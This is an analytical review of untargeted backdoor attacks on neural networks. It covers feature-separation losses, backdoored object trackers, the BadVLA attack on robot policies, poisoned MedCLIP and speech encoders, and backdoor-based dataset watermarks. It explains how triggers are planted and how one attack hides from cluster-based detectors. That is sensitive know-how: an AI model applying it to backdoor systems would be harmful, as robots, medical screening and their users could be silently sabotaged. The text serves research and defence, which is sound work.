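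A classifier with two features and three classes is enough to illustrate the effects and limits of distance in feature space. Its weight vectors, w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and w3 = (−0.5, −0.87), point 120 degrees apart. Each class's score is the weighted sum of the two features. A typical image of class 1 has the features (2, 0), which give the scores 2, −1 and −1, so the model correctly predicts class 1. Typical features are (−1, 1.74) for class 2 and (−1, −1.74) for class 3.

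| True class | Clean features | Triggered features | L1 distance | L2 distance | Answer with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 (correct) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (−1, 1.5) | 4.5 | 3.35 | 2 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 10) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1.74) | (−1, 11.74) | 10 | 10 | 2 (correct) |
| 3 | (−1, −1.74) | (−1, 8.26) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | (2, 0.3) | (−2, −0.3) | 4.6 | 4.04 | 3 |

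Moving the class 1 feature from (2, 0) to (6, 0) covers a distance of 4 and only raises the model's confidence in the correct class. Moving it to (−1, 1.5) covers 3.35 and changes the prediction to class 2. A separation term with squared L2 distance would reward the harmless move more, by 16 to 11.25. L1 distance ranks these two moves the other way round, but it can also favor a harmless move. The point (7, 0) is 5 away from (2, 0) by either measure, further than (−1, 1.5), and the model still predicts class 1.

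Now suppose the trigger adds (0, 10) to the features of every image. This moves all the features a long way, and the model answers class 2 for images from all three classes. That answer is correct for the images in class 2, so with equally many images in each class, the untargeted success rate is 67%. Although the attacker never chose class 2, the result is a targeted backdoor, with the favoured output that many detectors look for.

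The example also shows the confidence that Hein and colleagues describe. Turning the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives the clean class 1 image a 91% probability of class 1 and the triggered one a 99.7% probability of class 2.

A common shift like this is realistic because the same patch probably has a similar accidental effect on many images at the start of training, and the separation term enlarges that effect. The term compares each triggered image only with its own clean version, so it neither rewards nor penalises triggered images for ending up in the same place. In t-SNE plots of features from Li and colleagues' three backdoored trackers, the triggered frames tended to cluster together, away from the clean ones. We can only tell whether a real classifier would then give them all the same answer by counting how often it gives each wrong answer.

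Reversing the sign of every feature also reverses the sign of every score, so the class that had the highest score now has the lowest. If the model was right before, it is now certain to be wrong. After the reversal, an image that had the features (2, 0.3) goes to class 3, and one that had (2, −0.3) goes to class 2, so small differences between images of the same class are enough to send them to different wrong classes. The reversal moves the features about as far as the harmless change from (2, 0) to (6, 0).

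Training for distance need not reverse the feature vector. The reversed vector would be the furthest point available if the features had to keep their length, but the published losses don't fix the length. Many layers also set negative numbers to zero, so their features can't change sign. The cosine similarity in *BadVLA* is 0.21, far from the −1 of a full reversal.

He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, use a similar picture to analyse targeted backdoors. They draw two classes as discs, and the trigger shifts every point of one disc by the same distance in the same direction. The attack succeeds on the points that cross the boundary into the other class. They have to assume that the trigger doesn't point away from the target class, because that would move images further from the boundary. When an attack uses labels, training can adjust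 the model until the trigger's direction leads to the target. A separation term has no label to guide that adjustment, so distance alone doesn't guarantee that the model will make errors or that the errors will be spread across classes.

Distance and damage were only loosely related in the tracker experiment too. SiamFC's precision on videos with the trigger in the first frame had already fallen to 15.6% at a distance of 2.9, and tripling the distance lowered it only to 11.1%.

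### Keeping triggered features close in order to hide

Some attackers try to keep triggered features close to clean ones because a defender can detect a gap between them. Even ordinary label-based backdoors leave such a gap. He and colleagues plotted the features of images labelled as the target class in two of these attacks, and most of the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the clean ones. A defender who groups the features can find that cluster without knowing the trigger.

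Doan, Lao and Li, in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021), tried to remove this trace. As in Marksman a year later, they trained a second network together with the classifier to add faint noise to an image as its trigger. The noise has to lead the classifier to the attacker's target label while keeping the triggered features similar to the clean ones. The second network's loss therefore adds a distance between triggered and clean features, which training reduces, whereas a separation attack subtracts such a distance to increase it.

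Doan and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of features by how far, on average, you would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. When the points are single numbers, the distance is easy to compute by sorting both lists, pairing the numbers in order and measuring the gaps. They reduce the problem to this case by projecting the feature vectors onto each class's weight vector in turn, and then combine the results for all classes.

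The attack worked well against a defender who looks for clusters. The index used to score the clustering is 1 when the clusters separate triggered from clean images perfectly and about 0 when they do no better than chance. In one test on small photographs, the index was 0.98 for a BadNets attack and 0.04 for this attack, which still sent 99.8% of triggered images to the target class.

This attack compares sets, not pairs, so triggered images can be "close" to clean images as a group even when each one is far from its own clean version. An image that the model misclassifies must have moved away from the features of its clean version. In the small example, a hidden attack would move a class 1 image from (2, 0) to (−1, 1.74), where the typical images of class 2 are. It moves 3.47, more than the 3.35 that was enough to change the answer before, but its features now look like those of any other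 class 2 image.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poison in the Well*, also control where triggered features end up, but their aim is to make the attack work with very few poisoned examples. Before training, they design a trigger that gives triggered images similar features, so that a model can learn to classify them all as the target class. In their experiments, poisoning 0.01% of the training data was often enough.

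Both of these attacks are targeted. Doan and colleagues tested a single fixed target class and the all-to-all rule, which sends each class to the next. An attacker who wants both untargeted errors and hidden features has to place each triggered image among the clean images of some wrong class. A separation term can't do that, so the attacker would have to use wrong labels again or find something else with the same effect.

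## What happened when it was tried on object trackers and robots?

Moving triggered inputs away from clean ones in feature space does not guarantee wrong outputs, so only experiments can show whether a separation term works. The two most direct tests are on object trackers and robot policies. In both systems, each output affects later inputs, because a tracker decides where to look next from where it last found the object, and a robot's movement changes what its camera sees. Small errors can therefore grow. A classifier that labels separate photographs has no such feedback loop, so an attack that works on trackers and robots may be weaker there.

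### How a tracker finds an object and loses it

A user starts a tracker by drawing a box around an object in the first frame of a video. The tracker has to find the same object in every later frame, even if nothing like it appeared in training. Li and colleagues attacked three trackers, SiamFC, SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++. "Siam" is short for "Siamese", which refers to the network's two identical halves, one for the template and one for the search region.

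For each new frame, the tracker cuts out a search region based on the object's last known position. It scores each place in that region by comparing the features there with the template's. In the simplest version, it multiplies the two feature vectors number by number and adds up the results, so similar vectors get a high score. The place with the highest score becomes the object's new location, and the trackers with extra branches also adjust the box.

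Suppose the template has the features (3, 1). In the next frame, the object also has the features (3, 1), and a patch of background has (1, 2). The object scores 10 and the background 5, so the tracker stays on the object. If a trigger in the first frame has moved the template's features to (−1, 3), the object scores 0 and the background still scores 5, so the tracker jumps to the background. These trackers normally keep the template from the first frame for the whole video, so they compare every later frame with the corrupted template.

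In this small example, a trigger that stays on the object would do no harm, because the object's features would also move to (−1, 3) and the two would match again with a score of 10. The real trackers, however, usually did worse when the trigger was in more frames. This may be because the trigger changes the features across much of the search region, so that the object no longer stands out from its surroundings.

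### Results on three trackers

The trigger was a small black-and-white square covering 1% of the search area. Li and colleagues added it to either the first frame or the first 10% of frames. For comparison, they used the attack that swaps the labels of the right and wrong boxes, called label flipping here.

The main test set, OTB100, has 100 videos of roughly 100 to 4,000 frames each. The table gives the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted boxes cover the true ones.

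| Tracker | Training | Clean video | Trigger in first frame | Trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | No backdoor | 58.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| SiamFC | Label flipping | 53.8 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| SiamFC | Separation term | 57.8 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| SiamRPN++ | No backdoor | 63.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| SiamRPN++ | Label flipping | 54.9 | 21.0 | 15.8 |
| SiamRPN++ | Separation term | 55.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
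| SiamFC++ | No backdoor | 64.1 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| SiamFC++ | Label flipping | 60.8 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| SiamFC++ | Separation term | 62.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 |

The separation term made the biggest difference on SiamFC++. When the trigger appeared only in the first frame, the overlap score was 18.8 after the attack with the separation term and 57.8 after label flipping. Label flipping barely worked on this tracker, since the same square trigger lowered the score to 59.8 even without a backdoor. The attack with the separation term also did less harm than label flipping on clean video, where the tracker scored 62.7.

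The effect lasted through long videos. On LaSOT, a test set whose videos average about 2,500 frames, a trigger in the first frame lowered the score of the backdoored SiamFC++ from 49.3 to 16.4. One triggered frame was less effective on GOT10K, whose videos are only about 100 frames long, lowering the score from 70.5 to 35.8. The attacker had to put the trigger in the first 10% of frames to lower it to 13.3. Li and colleagues got similar results on OTB100 with three other trigger patterns and with trackers trained on other datasets.

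The backdoor substantially lowered SiamRPN++'s scores on clean videos. Its score fell from 63.2 to 55.7 on OTB100, by 13.2 points on GOT10K and by 10.4 points on LaSOT. A customer who knew what SiamRPN++ should score without a backdoor would probably notice. Li and colleagues describe the attack as largely preserving performance on clean videos, which is fair for SiamFC++ but not for SiamRPN++. Label flipping lowered this tracker's clean scores by about as much, so the separation term may not be the cause.

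### Does the distance cause the damage?

Li and colleagues argue that feature distance explains which attacks succeed, and their comparison of trackers partly supports this. Label flipping worked very well on SiamFC, where it increased the distance between triggered and clean features, and hardly worked on SiamFC++, where it did not increase that distance. But an attack on a tracker can do a lot of damage without a large gap in the backbone's features. SiamRPN++'s triggered and clean features also stayed close together after label flipping, yet a trigger in the first frame lowered its overlap score from 54.9 to 21.0.

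Li and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained SiamFC several times, each time applying the separation term to a different share of the training frames. They measured precision, which reflects how accurately the tracker predicts the object's centre.

| Share of frames with the separation term | Feature distance | Precision, clean video | Precision, trigger in first frame | Precision, trigger in first 10% of frames |
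|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 55.6 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 79.0 | 31.3 | 19.4 |
| 6% | 1.69 | 75.8 | 19.2 | 11.0 |
| 8% | 4.27 | 77.7 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 8.46 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 7.9 |

The triggered frames enter this training only through the separation term, so that term must cause the damage. As in the single training run described earlier, most of the damage occurs at fairly small distances. Precision with the trigger in the first frame halves when the distance doubles from about 0.5 to 1. At 4%, the backdoored tracker was as precise on clean video as one without a backdoor, and a trigger in the first 10% of frames still reduced its precision to 19.4%.

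These results show that a separation term can break a tracker, but not that it is the best way to do so. Label flipping corrupts only the classification branch, and SiamFC++ has two others. An attacker who controls training could also give those branches false labels, but Li and colleagues did not compare their method with such an attack. In SiamFC, which has only the classification branch, label flipping did as much damage as the separation term, but it left the tracker with a clean overlap score four points lower than the separation term did.

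### What the failures looked like

The backdoored SiamFC++ trackers failed in several ways. Some followed a different object, and others drew a box much larger or smaller than it should have been. In some videos, the tracker first followed the wrong object and then returned to the right one, probably because the right one moved back into the box. In others, the trigger had no visible effect. Li and colleagues illustrate each behaviour but do not count how often it occurred.

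They also printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. In both videos, the backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much smaller than the object, and in the iPad video it ended up following something else. This shows that the trigger can still work after being printed and filmed. Two videos are too few to estimate how often it would work in other lighting or from other distances.

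### Results on robot policies

A VLA policy controls a robot one step at a time. Given an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", it returns seven numbers at each step. Three specify how the gripper moves, three specify how it rotates, and one specifies whether it opens or closes. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy chooses the next movement.

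*BadVLA* mainly attacked OpenVLA, an openly available policy with 7 billion parameters, and tested it in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. Of the four groups of tasks used, three vary the arrangement of the objects, the objects themselves or the goal, and the fourth contains longer tasks. For each group, the attack started from a version of OpenVLA already trained on those tasks. It then trained that version in the two stages described earlier, first separating triggered features from clean ones (the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.98 to 0.21) and then restoring performance with clean images only.

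The team tried three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. The mug and the stick represent ordinary objects a robot might see while working. The table shows how often the policy completed its task, averaged over the four groups.

| Trigger | No backdoor, clean | No backdoor, triggered | Backdoored, clean | Backdoored, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
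| Red mug | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.3% |

The robot results are much clearer than the tracker results. The triggers hardly affected policies without a backdoor, and adding the backdoor made little difference to performance on clean tasks. The backdoored policy completed no triggered tasks in 10 of the 12 combinations of trigger and task group, and 5% in the other two.

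The individual success rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the team probably ran each test about 60 times. If so, a difference of 1.7 points in one task group comes from a single run, and most of the small losses on clean tasks could be chance. Zero successes in 60 runs could also occur with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The trigger's effect is too large for this uncertainty to change the overall conclusion.

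However, the success rate doesn't measure how wrong or dangerous the robot's individual movements were. A robot that misses the soup can by a centimetre fails the task, as does one that swings its arm across the room. In the plotted examples, the triggered arm started normally, then drifted from the correct path until the accumulated errors made it fail to grasp the object.

The trigger still worked when the pixel block covered only 1% of the image, though somewhat less reliably than at 5% or 10%. The block's position made little difference. The team also attacked another policy, SpatialVLA, on three simpler simulated tasks. With the trigger present, success fell to zero on all three, from 70% for the policy without a backdoor. Without the trigger, success stayed at 70% on two tasks and fell from 80% to 70% on the third. These success rates are all multiples of 10%, so the test may have involved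 very few runs.

### What *BadVLA* counts as attack success

*BadVLA* combines damage on triggered tasks and performance on clean ones in a single number:

attack success rate = (1 − T / T₀) × (C / C₀)

Here C and T are the backdoored policy's success rates on clean and triggered tasks, and C₀ and T₀ are the same rates for the policy without a backdoor. The result can't exceed 100%.

On the longer tasks with the pixel block as the trigger, for example, the policy without a backdoor completed 96.7% with or without the trigger. The backdoored policy completed 95.0% of the clean tasks and none of the triggered ones. The attack success rate is therefore (1 − 0/96.7) × (95.0/96.7) = 98.2%.

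The robot failed in every triggered run. The score falls 1.8 percentage points short of 100% only because performance on clean tasks dropped slightly. The formula is reasonable as an overall grade for the attacker, but T is a better measure of what the trigger does.

When the team removed the separation term from the method, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, but the policy still completed 92.1% of clean tasks. This is the most convincing evidence that the separation term creates the backdoor, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

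Removing the anchor also lowered the rate, to 76.5% on average and 40.3% on the longer tasks, but only because clean success fell. The trigger was as effective without the anchor as with it. On the longer tasks, clean success was 38.3%, against 95.0% for the policy without a backdoor. The ratio of the two is 40.3%, the same as the rate, so the first factor must have been 1, which means the policy completed no triggered tasks. The same calculation gives zero for the other three groups.

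The 95.0% in this calculation differs from the 96.7% in the main results for the same tasks, though it is not a mistake. As a result, the paper gives the attack's success rate on the longer tasks as 98.2% in one place and 100% in another, and the average for the pixel block as both 98.3% and 98.8%.

### Weak competitors

*BadVLA* compares its method with two others. The first pairs triggered images with a random movement, much as Gu and colleagues gave triggered road signs random labels. The second trains the policy to respond to the trigger with movements as far as possible from the correct ones. Both reduced success on clean tasks to zero for every trigger and group of tasks tested.

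A robot that fails at everything has no backdoor in any useful sense, and the formula gives these attacks 0%. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether a separation term is better than false labels, because other researchers have used false movements to train robot policies that still worked on clean tasks. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot policies, includes a backdoor whose trigger is an object in the scene and whose false label is a movement sequence chosen in advance. The backdoored OpenVLA still completed 91.8% of clean tasks on average. It carried out the chosen sequence, a harder goal than making the robot fail, in 50.4% of triggered runs.

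Random movements do seem to be a poor choice of false label. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger and compared two kinds of false movement on SmolVLA, a VLA policy. With random movements, the policy completed 69% to 79% of clean tasks, depending on the task. When the false labels reversed each correct movement, it completed 90% to 92%, and the attack succeeded more often. Guo and colleagues suggest that a policy struggles to learn a consistent rule from labels that vary so much. Even so, the policy trained on random labels kept most of its normal ability. The zeros in *BadVLA* may therefore reflect how that paper set up the two competing attacks, and a better-designed attack with false labels might have done well.

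### What other groups found

Two later papers reran the *BadVLA* attack in LIBERO. The table compares their attack success rates on OpenVLA with the original rates for the pixel block. The second column of figures is also for a patch of pixels.

| Group of tasks | *BadVLA* | Li and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different arrangements | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.4% |
| Different objects | 98.4% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
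| Different goals | 96.6% | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Longer tasks | 98.2% | 100.0% | 80.5% |

The *AttackVLA* benchmark also tested SpatialVLA and a third policy, π0-fast. With the patch, average attack success was 99.5% on SpatialVLA and 98.8% on π0-fast. With a red mug, it was above 98% on all three policies. π0-fast converts movements into tokens differently from OpenVLA, which ruled out two of the other attacks in the benchmark. The separation attack acts on features much earlier in the model, which may be why it still worked on π0-fast.

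These rates are not directly comparable with the original ones. Li and colleagues define attack success as the share of triggered tasks that the policy doesn't complete, so they also count tasks that it would have failed without the trigger. They acknowledge this problem and call for more refined measures. Another backdoored SpatialVLA in the same benchmark completed only 14% to 23% of the longer tasks without any trigger, so a trigger that did nothing to it would have a "success rate" of around 80%. The problem is probably small for OpenVLA, because it usually completes its tasks.

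Guo and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical robot, which neither of the other teams did. They used the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm with six joints, and gave it five tasks, including opening a drawer, pressing a button and pushing a tennis ball. They attacked five policies, only one of which, OpenVLA, was in the original paper. Attack success ranged from 54% to 76% and averaged 67% over all combinations of policy and task. The attack also lowered success rates on clean inputs. On π0, for example, the rate for picking up a block and putting it in a bin fell from 100% to 92.5%.

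Guo and colleagues blame the visual trigger, because lighting, viewpoint and background change more in a real room than in a simulator. That is plausible, and *AttackVLA* reports a similar drop for another backdoor with a visual trigger, which worked on π0-fast in 94% of simulated runs but only 20% of runs on a real arm. But Guo and colleagues did not test their explanation by varying the lighting or viewpoint separately. They also had an interest in the result, since their own attack competes with *BadVLA* and the main advantage they claim for it is that it needs no visual trigger.

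Their figures are also hard to interpret because of how they measure attack success. They define it as the share of triggered runs in which the attack makes the task fail. On the longer simulated tasks, one of the backdoored policies failed 55% of clean runs, yet its attack success rate was only 46%. If that rate counted every failed run, the policy would have failed less often with the trigger than without it. They may have excluded ordinary failures, but they don't explain how.

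The evidence that the attack works in simulation is strong, because separate groups found large effects on several policies. The evidence on physical robots comes from one paper, which found a smaller effect. A robot that fails two times out of three when someone puts an object on the table is still dangerous or useless, depending on the job, but an attacker couldn't count on any particular run failing.

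### Pretrained encoders

An encoder is a model that only computes features, which other people use for their own tasks. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied a separation term to MedCLIP, a model that places chest X-rays and medical texts in the same feature space. MedCLIP classifies an X-ray by comparing its features with those of a written description of each possible diagnosis and choosing the closest.

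A small patch barely changed the features of an X-ray in the original model. The attack's loss therefore rewards the backdoored encoder for keeping the original encoder's features for clean X-rays and for giving triggered X-rays features unlike those the original encoder gave them. The first stage of *BadVLA*, which appeared more than a year later, has nearly the same design.

Jin and colleagues measure cosine similarity instead of squared distance. Cosine similarity can't go below −1, so this separation term reaches its limit when the new features point in exactly the opposite direction from the old ones. Making the features larger doesn't change the similarity. Cosine similarity is a sensible choice for MedCLIP because the model also uses it to compare images with texts, so turning an image's features away from their old direction directly lowers their similarity to the correct description.

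Jin and colleagues used this loss alone as an untargeted attack and measured how far accuracy fell on triggered X-rays. They also used it to prepare the encoder for a targeted attack with false labels, which reached a 99% success rate with 0.05% of the image-text data mislabelled. That rate doesn't measure how effective feature distance is without false labels.

Two of the datasets have only two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, so errors on them can't show whether an attack is untargeted. Even so, if a hospital used such an encoder to screen for pneumonia, a patch in the corner of an X-ray could change a diagnosis.

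Attackers can also control where triggered features go. *BadEncoder* (2021), an earlier attack that Jin and colleagues used for comparison, moves them towards the features of an image from a chosen class. It is therefore a targeted attack, and the attacker has to know at least one task the model will later be used for and one class in that task.

Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, did this without choosing a class. They attacked two speech encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, using everyday sounds such as a siren or a barking dog as triggers. Their loss moves the features of every triggered recording towards one fixed vector, unrelated to what anyone said. Of the vectors and distance measures they tried, a vector of all ones with cosine distance worked best. The trigger significantly reduced performance on nine tasks, including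 speech recognition and speaker verification.

This attack is closely related to the separation attack, but the two exploit different weaknesses. A separation term moves triggered features far from clean ones but may leave the differences among them intact, so a later layer could in principle still use those differences. A fixed vector removes them, so if the attack worked perfectly, no later layer could recover what the recording contained. This attack therefore doesn't depend on how later layers respond to unfamiliar features.

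The fixed vector doesn't suit an attacker who wants varied errors. If all triggered recordings have the same features, a classifier trained on the encoder has to assign them all to the same class. The attacker doesn't know in advance which class it will be, but anyone who tests the finished classifier with the trigger can find out. Yun and colleagues call their attack untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose a class, yet on a classification task it could behave much like a targeted backdoor.

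The choice of which layer to attack also mattered. Some developers use only the encoder's last layer, while others combine features from all its layers. An attack on the last layer would leave useful information in the earlier ones. Yun and colleagues got the best results by attacking a single middle layer, because the damage then spread to every layer after it.

### Ordinary image classifiers

No published work appears to show a separation term alone giving an ordinary image classifier an untargeted backdoor. Wu and Zhang reviewed earlier attacks in 2025, including several that work in feature space, and described all of them as tying a trigger to a predetermined target.

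MedCLIP comes closest to a standard classifier, since Jin and colleagues tested it on classifying X-rays. But it labels each image with the text whose features are most similar to the image's, and it has no final layer trained on a fixed list of classes.

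## How else can a backdoor be made untargeted?

An attacker can also manipulate the model's output instead of its features, either by giving triggered images false labels or by changing the loss on the model's scores for them. Researchers have tested several such methods on ordinary image classifiers. Some need access only to the training data, while others need control of the whole training process.

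### Random labels

Gu and colleagues gave triggered road signs random wrong labels in 2017. Li and colleagues used nearly the same method for one of their two dataset watermarks. They added a small black-and-white square to 10% of the training images and relabeled each of those images with a class drawn at random from all K classes.

The draw includes the image's true class, so with ten classes about one triggered image in ten keeps its correct label. This limits how well the attack can work. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. If triggered images carry each of K labels equally often, whatever they show, the model minimizes its average loss on them by giving every class a probability of 1/K. Small accidental differences between nearly equal probabilities then decide the answer, so the model should be right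 about one time in K, or half the time with two classes. Gu and colleagues drew only from the wrong classes, which with two classes would make the model wrong every time.

The 92.3% success rate on CIFAR-10 is close to the 90% this reasoning predicts, and two other trigger patterns gave 84.5% and 87.8%. On 50 classes from ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured 82% rather than the predicted 98%, so the model still recognised some of the triggered images.

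### Keeping the labels correct

Anyone who sees a picture of a cat labelled "truck" can spot the watermark. Li and colleagues therefore designed a clean-label watermark, which leaves every label correct and adds faint noise to some of the images, with a different pattern for each. The owner adds the black-and-white square only when testing a suspect model, so it never appears in the training data.

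Finding the right noise is an optimisation problem with two levels, because the owner chooses the noise but the model's weights depend on it. At the inner level, a model trains on the altered dataset in the ordinary way. At the outer level, the owner adjusts the noise so that this trained model does badly on triggered images. The outer level maximises

average of [ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ × H(f(x′))]

where f(x′) now stands for the probabilities the model gives to the classes for a triggered image. The loss ℓ is high when the true class y gets a low probability. H is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly they are spread. It is zero when the model is certain of one class and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. Li and colleagues gave it a weight λ of 2. Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to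 the noise, so they alternate between the two levels a few times instead.

Li and colleagues use entropy as a substitute for dispersion, which means that images of the same class get many different answers. They can't optimise dispersion directly because the model's answer is the class with the highest probability, so a tiny change to the noise usually changes no answers and gives the optimisation no slope to follow. Entropy changes smoothly, so it does provide a slope. The entropy of several images' averaged probabilities is also at least as high as the average of their individual entropies, so raising the entropy for each image guarantees a certain spread in the average for the class. The lemma in the paper is much weaker because it divides this guarantee by the number of images, but the first step of its proof gives the stronger version.

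Even the stronger version acts on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that the answers vary. Suppose a model with three classes gives every triggered image the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy is 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10, yet every image gets the same answer. A model could also choose different classes for different images with complete certainty, in which case the answers would vary widely but the entropy would be zero. In the experiments, a larger λ did increase the dispersion of the answers, with little effect on the success rate.

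The table compares the two watermarks. The last column counts only images that the model classified correctly without the trigger, so it is the better measure of the trigger's effect.

| Watermark | Dataset | Clean accuracy without watermark | Clean accuracy with watermark | Success, all images | Success, images correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
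| Random labels | ImageNet, 50 classes | 67.3% | 62.6% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Clean labels | CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| Clean labels | ImageNet, 50 classes | 67.3% | 59.6% | 74.0% | 60.0% |

The clean-label watermark lowers accuracy more and works less well. Its success rates apply only to triggered images of the single class for which Li and colleagues designed the noise. When they designed it for all classes at once, success fell to 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 42.0% on ImageNet, where the model already misclassified 41.4% of images without the trigger. They also report that the results vary a lot with the random starting point of training.

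Both watermarks are poison-only attacks, but the clean-label one also requires the owner to train a stand-in model to design the noise. The stand-in does not have to match the model that someone later trains on the data. Noise designed with ResNet-18 had success rates of 74% to 79% on three other networks.

### Proving that someone used the dataset

As mentioned earlier, the owner checks how far the trigger lowers the probability that a suspect model gives to the true class, which requires only the probabilities the model returns. They do this for m images that the model classifies correctly. A paired t-test then compares the average drop with a threshold τ:

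t = (average drop − τ) / (s / √m)

where s is the standard deviation of the drops. If 100 images had an average drop of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a threshold of 0.25 would give t = 0.51 / 0.03 = 17. Such a value would be extraordinarily unlikely if the true average drop were only 0.25. The p-value expresses how unlikely, and the owner concludes that the model used the dataset if it is small enough.

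With this threshold and 100 images from CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁶ for the random-label watermark and 10⁻¹⁴ for the clean-label one. With 30 images from ImageNet, the p-values were about 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003, respectively. Li and colleagues also tested models without a watermark, and watermarked models with the wrong trigger. The p-value was above 0.95 every time, so the test produced no false positives.

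The threshold matters most for the clean-label watermark. On CIFAR-10, the wrong trigger also lowered the watermarked model's probability for the true class by 0.19 on average. With a threshold of 0.1, the p-value would have been 0.005, and the wrong trigger would have passed the test as the right one. An owner therefore has to measure in advance how strongly a watermarked model reacts to other patterns.

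Later papers accept that such watermarks are effective but still object to the errors they cause. *HoneyImage* (2025) rates backdoor watermarks "good" on effectiveness but "poor" on data integrity, and *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the misclassifications as inherent to the method.

### Training against the correct answer

An attacker who controls training can change the loss. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a classifier together with an autoencoder, a network that takes an image and produces a slightly altered copy. The autoencoder gives each image its own trigger. Both networks train with an "Evasion Loss", which is meant to make the classifier give triggered images random wrong labels.

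With ResNet-18 as the classifier, the attack's success rate was 96.48% on CIFAR-10, 91.27% on GTSRB (a set of German road signs) and 90.83% on ImageNet. With VGG-16, it was 89.72% on CIFAR-10 and 97.78% on ImageNet. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time. VGG-16's rate is about the same, but ResNet-18's is well above it, so that classifier must have learned to avoid the correct answer.

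Wu and Zhang describe the Evasion Loss as a modified cross-entropy that pushes triggered images away from their true class. Such a loss doesn't necessarily spread the errors across the other classes. Suppose the true class is 1 and the loss depends only on the probability of class 1. The probabilities (0.02, 0.98, 0) and (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) then give the same loss. If class 2 is slightly ahead early in training, the model can keep lowering its loss by raising the probability of class 2 alone. Wu and Zhang report that the attack does collapse in this way (Wu worked on both papers).

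### Flipped labels and normalised scores

Wu and Zhang designed *CUBA* to avoid that collapse. They also train a second network to make a faint trigger for each image. The total loss has three parts. The first penalises visible differences between the triggered image and the original, and the second is the ordinary loss on clean images. The third is computed on triggered images and contains both of the paper's main ideas.

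A classifier's label is usually a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Wu and Zhang flip it, so that the true class has a 0 and every wrong class has a 1. The loss for a triggered image is then

−Σ log p_t, summed over every class t except the true one

This loss is lowest when the true class has zero probability and the wrong classes share the rest equally. If any wrong class has a probability near zero, its logarithm makes the loss very large, so the model can't get a low loss by putting all the probability on one wrong class.

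Flipped labels are closely related to random ones. If an attacker drew a new random wrong label for each triggered image at every training step, the average loss would be the flipped-label loss divided by K − 1, where K is the number of classes. Using the flipped label gives this average directly, without the noise of random draws. If the attacker instead publishes a dataset with random wrong labels, each triggered image keeps a single label, which a large network can memorise.

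Wu and Zhang also normalise the scores before computing this loss. The technique comes from *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make classifiers less confident about unfamiliar images. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the model's answer. The scores (0, 2, 1) give class 2 a probability of 67%, while (0, 10, 5) give it 99%. If class 2 is the label, the larger scores have the lower loss, so training keeps enlarging the scores long after the answer is right. In a backdoored model, the same process can turn a small lead for one wrong class into near certainty.

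Normalising divides the scores by their length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and then by a fixed number τ called the temperature. The scores (0, 2, 1) and (0, 10, 5) become identical, so enlarging them no longer lowers the loss. Only their relative sizes matter, and the flipped label determines which relative sizes are best. Take three classes, with class 1 correct and τ = 1:

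| Scores before normalising | Probabilities after normalising | Flipped-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1, 1) | 13%, 44%, 44% | 1.66 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 14%, 58%, 28% | 1.81 |

The even split has the lower loss, and the model can't make up the difference by enlarging its scores.

It is less clear how much normalising contributes, because flipped labels already favour an even split without it. Wu and Zhang argue that both normalising and flipped labels are necessary, but they don't test flipped labels alone. The effect of normalising also depends on the temperature. With τ = 1, no class can be more than about four times as probable as another. With τ = 0.04, which Wei and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, normalised scores can differ by as much as 35, so the model can still be practically certain. Even nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee scattered answers, because if class 2 is always slightly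 ahead for images of class 1, the model assigns them all to class 2.

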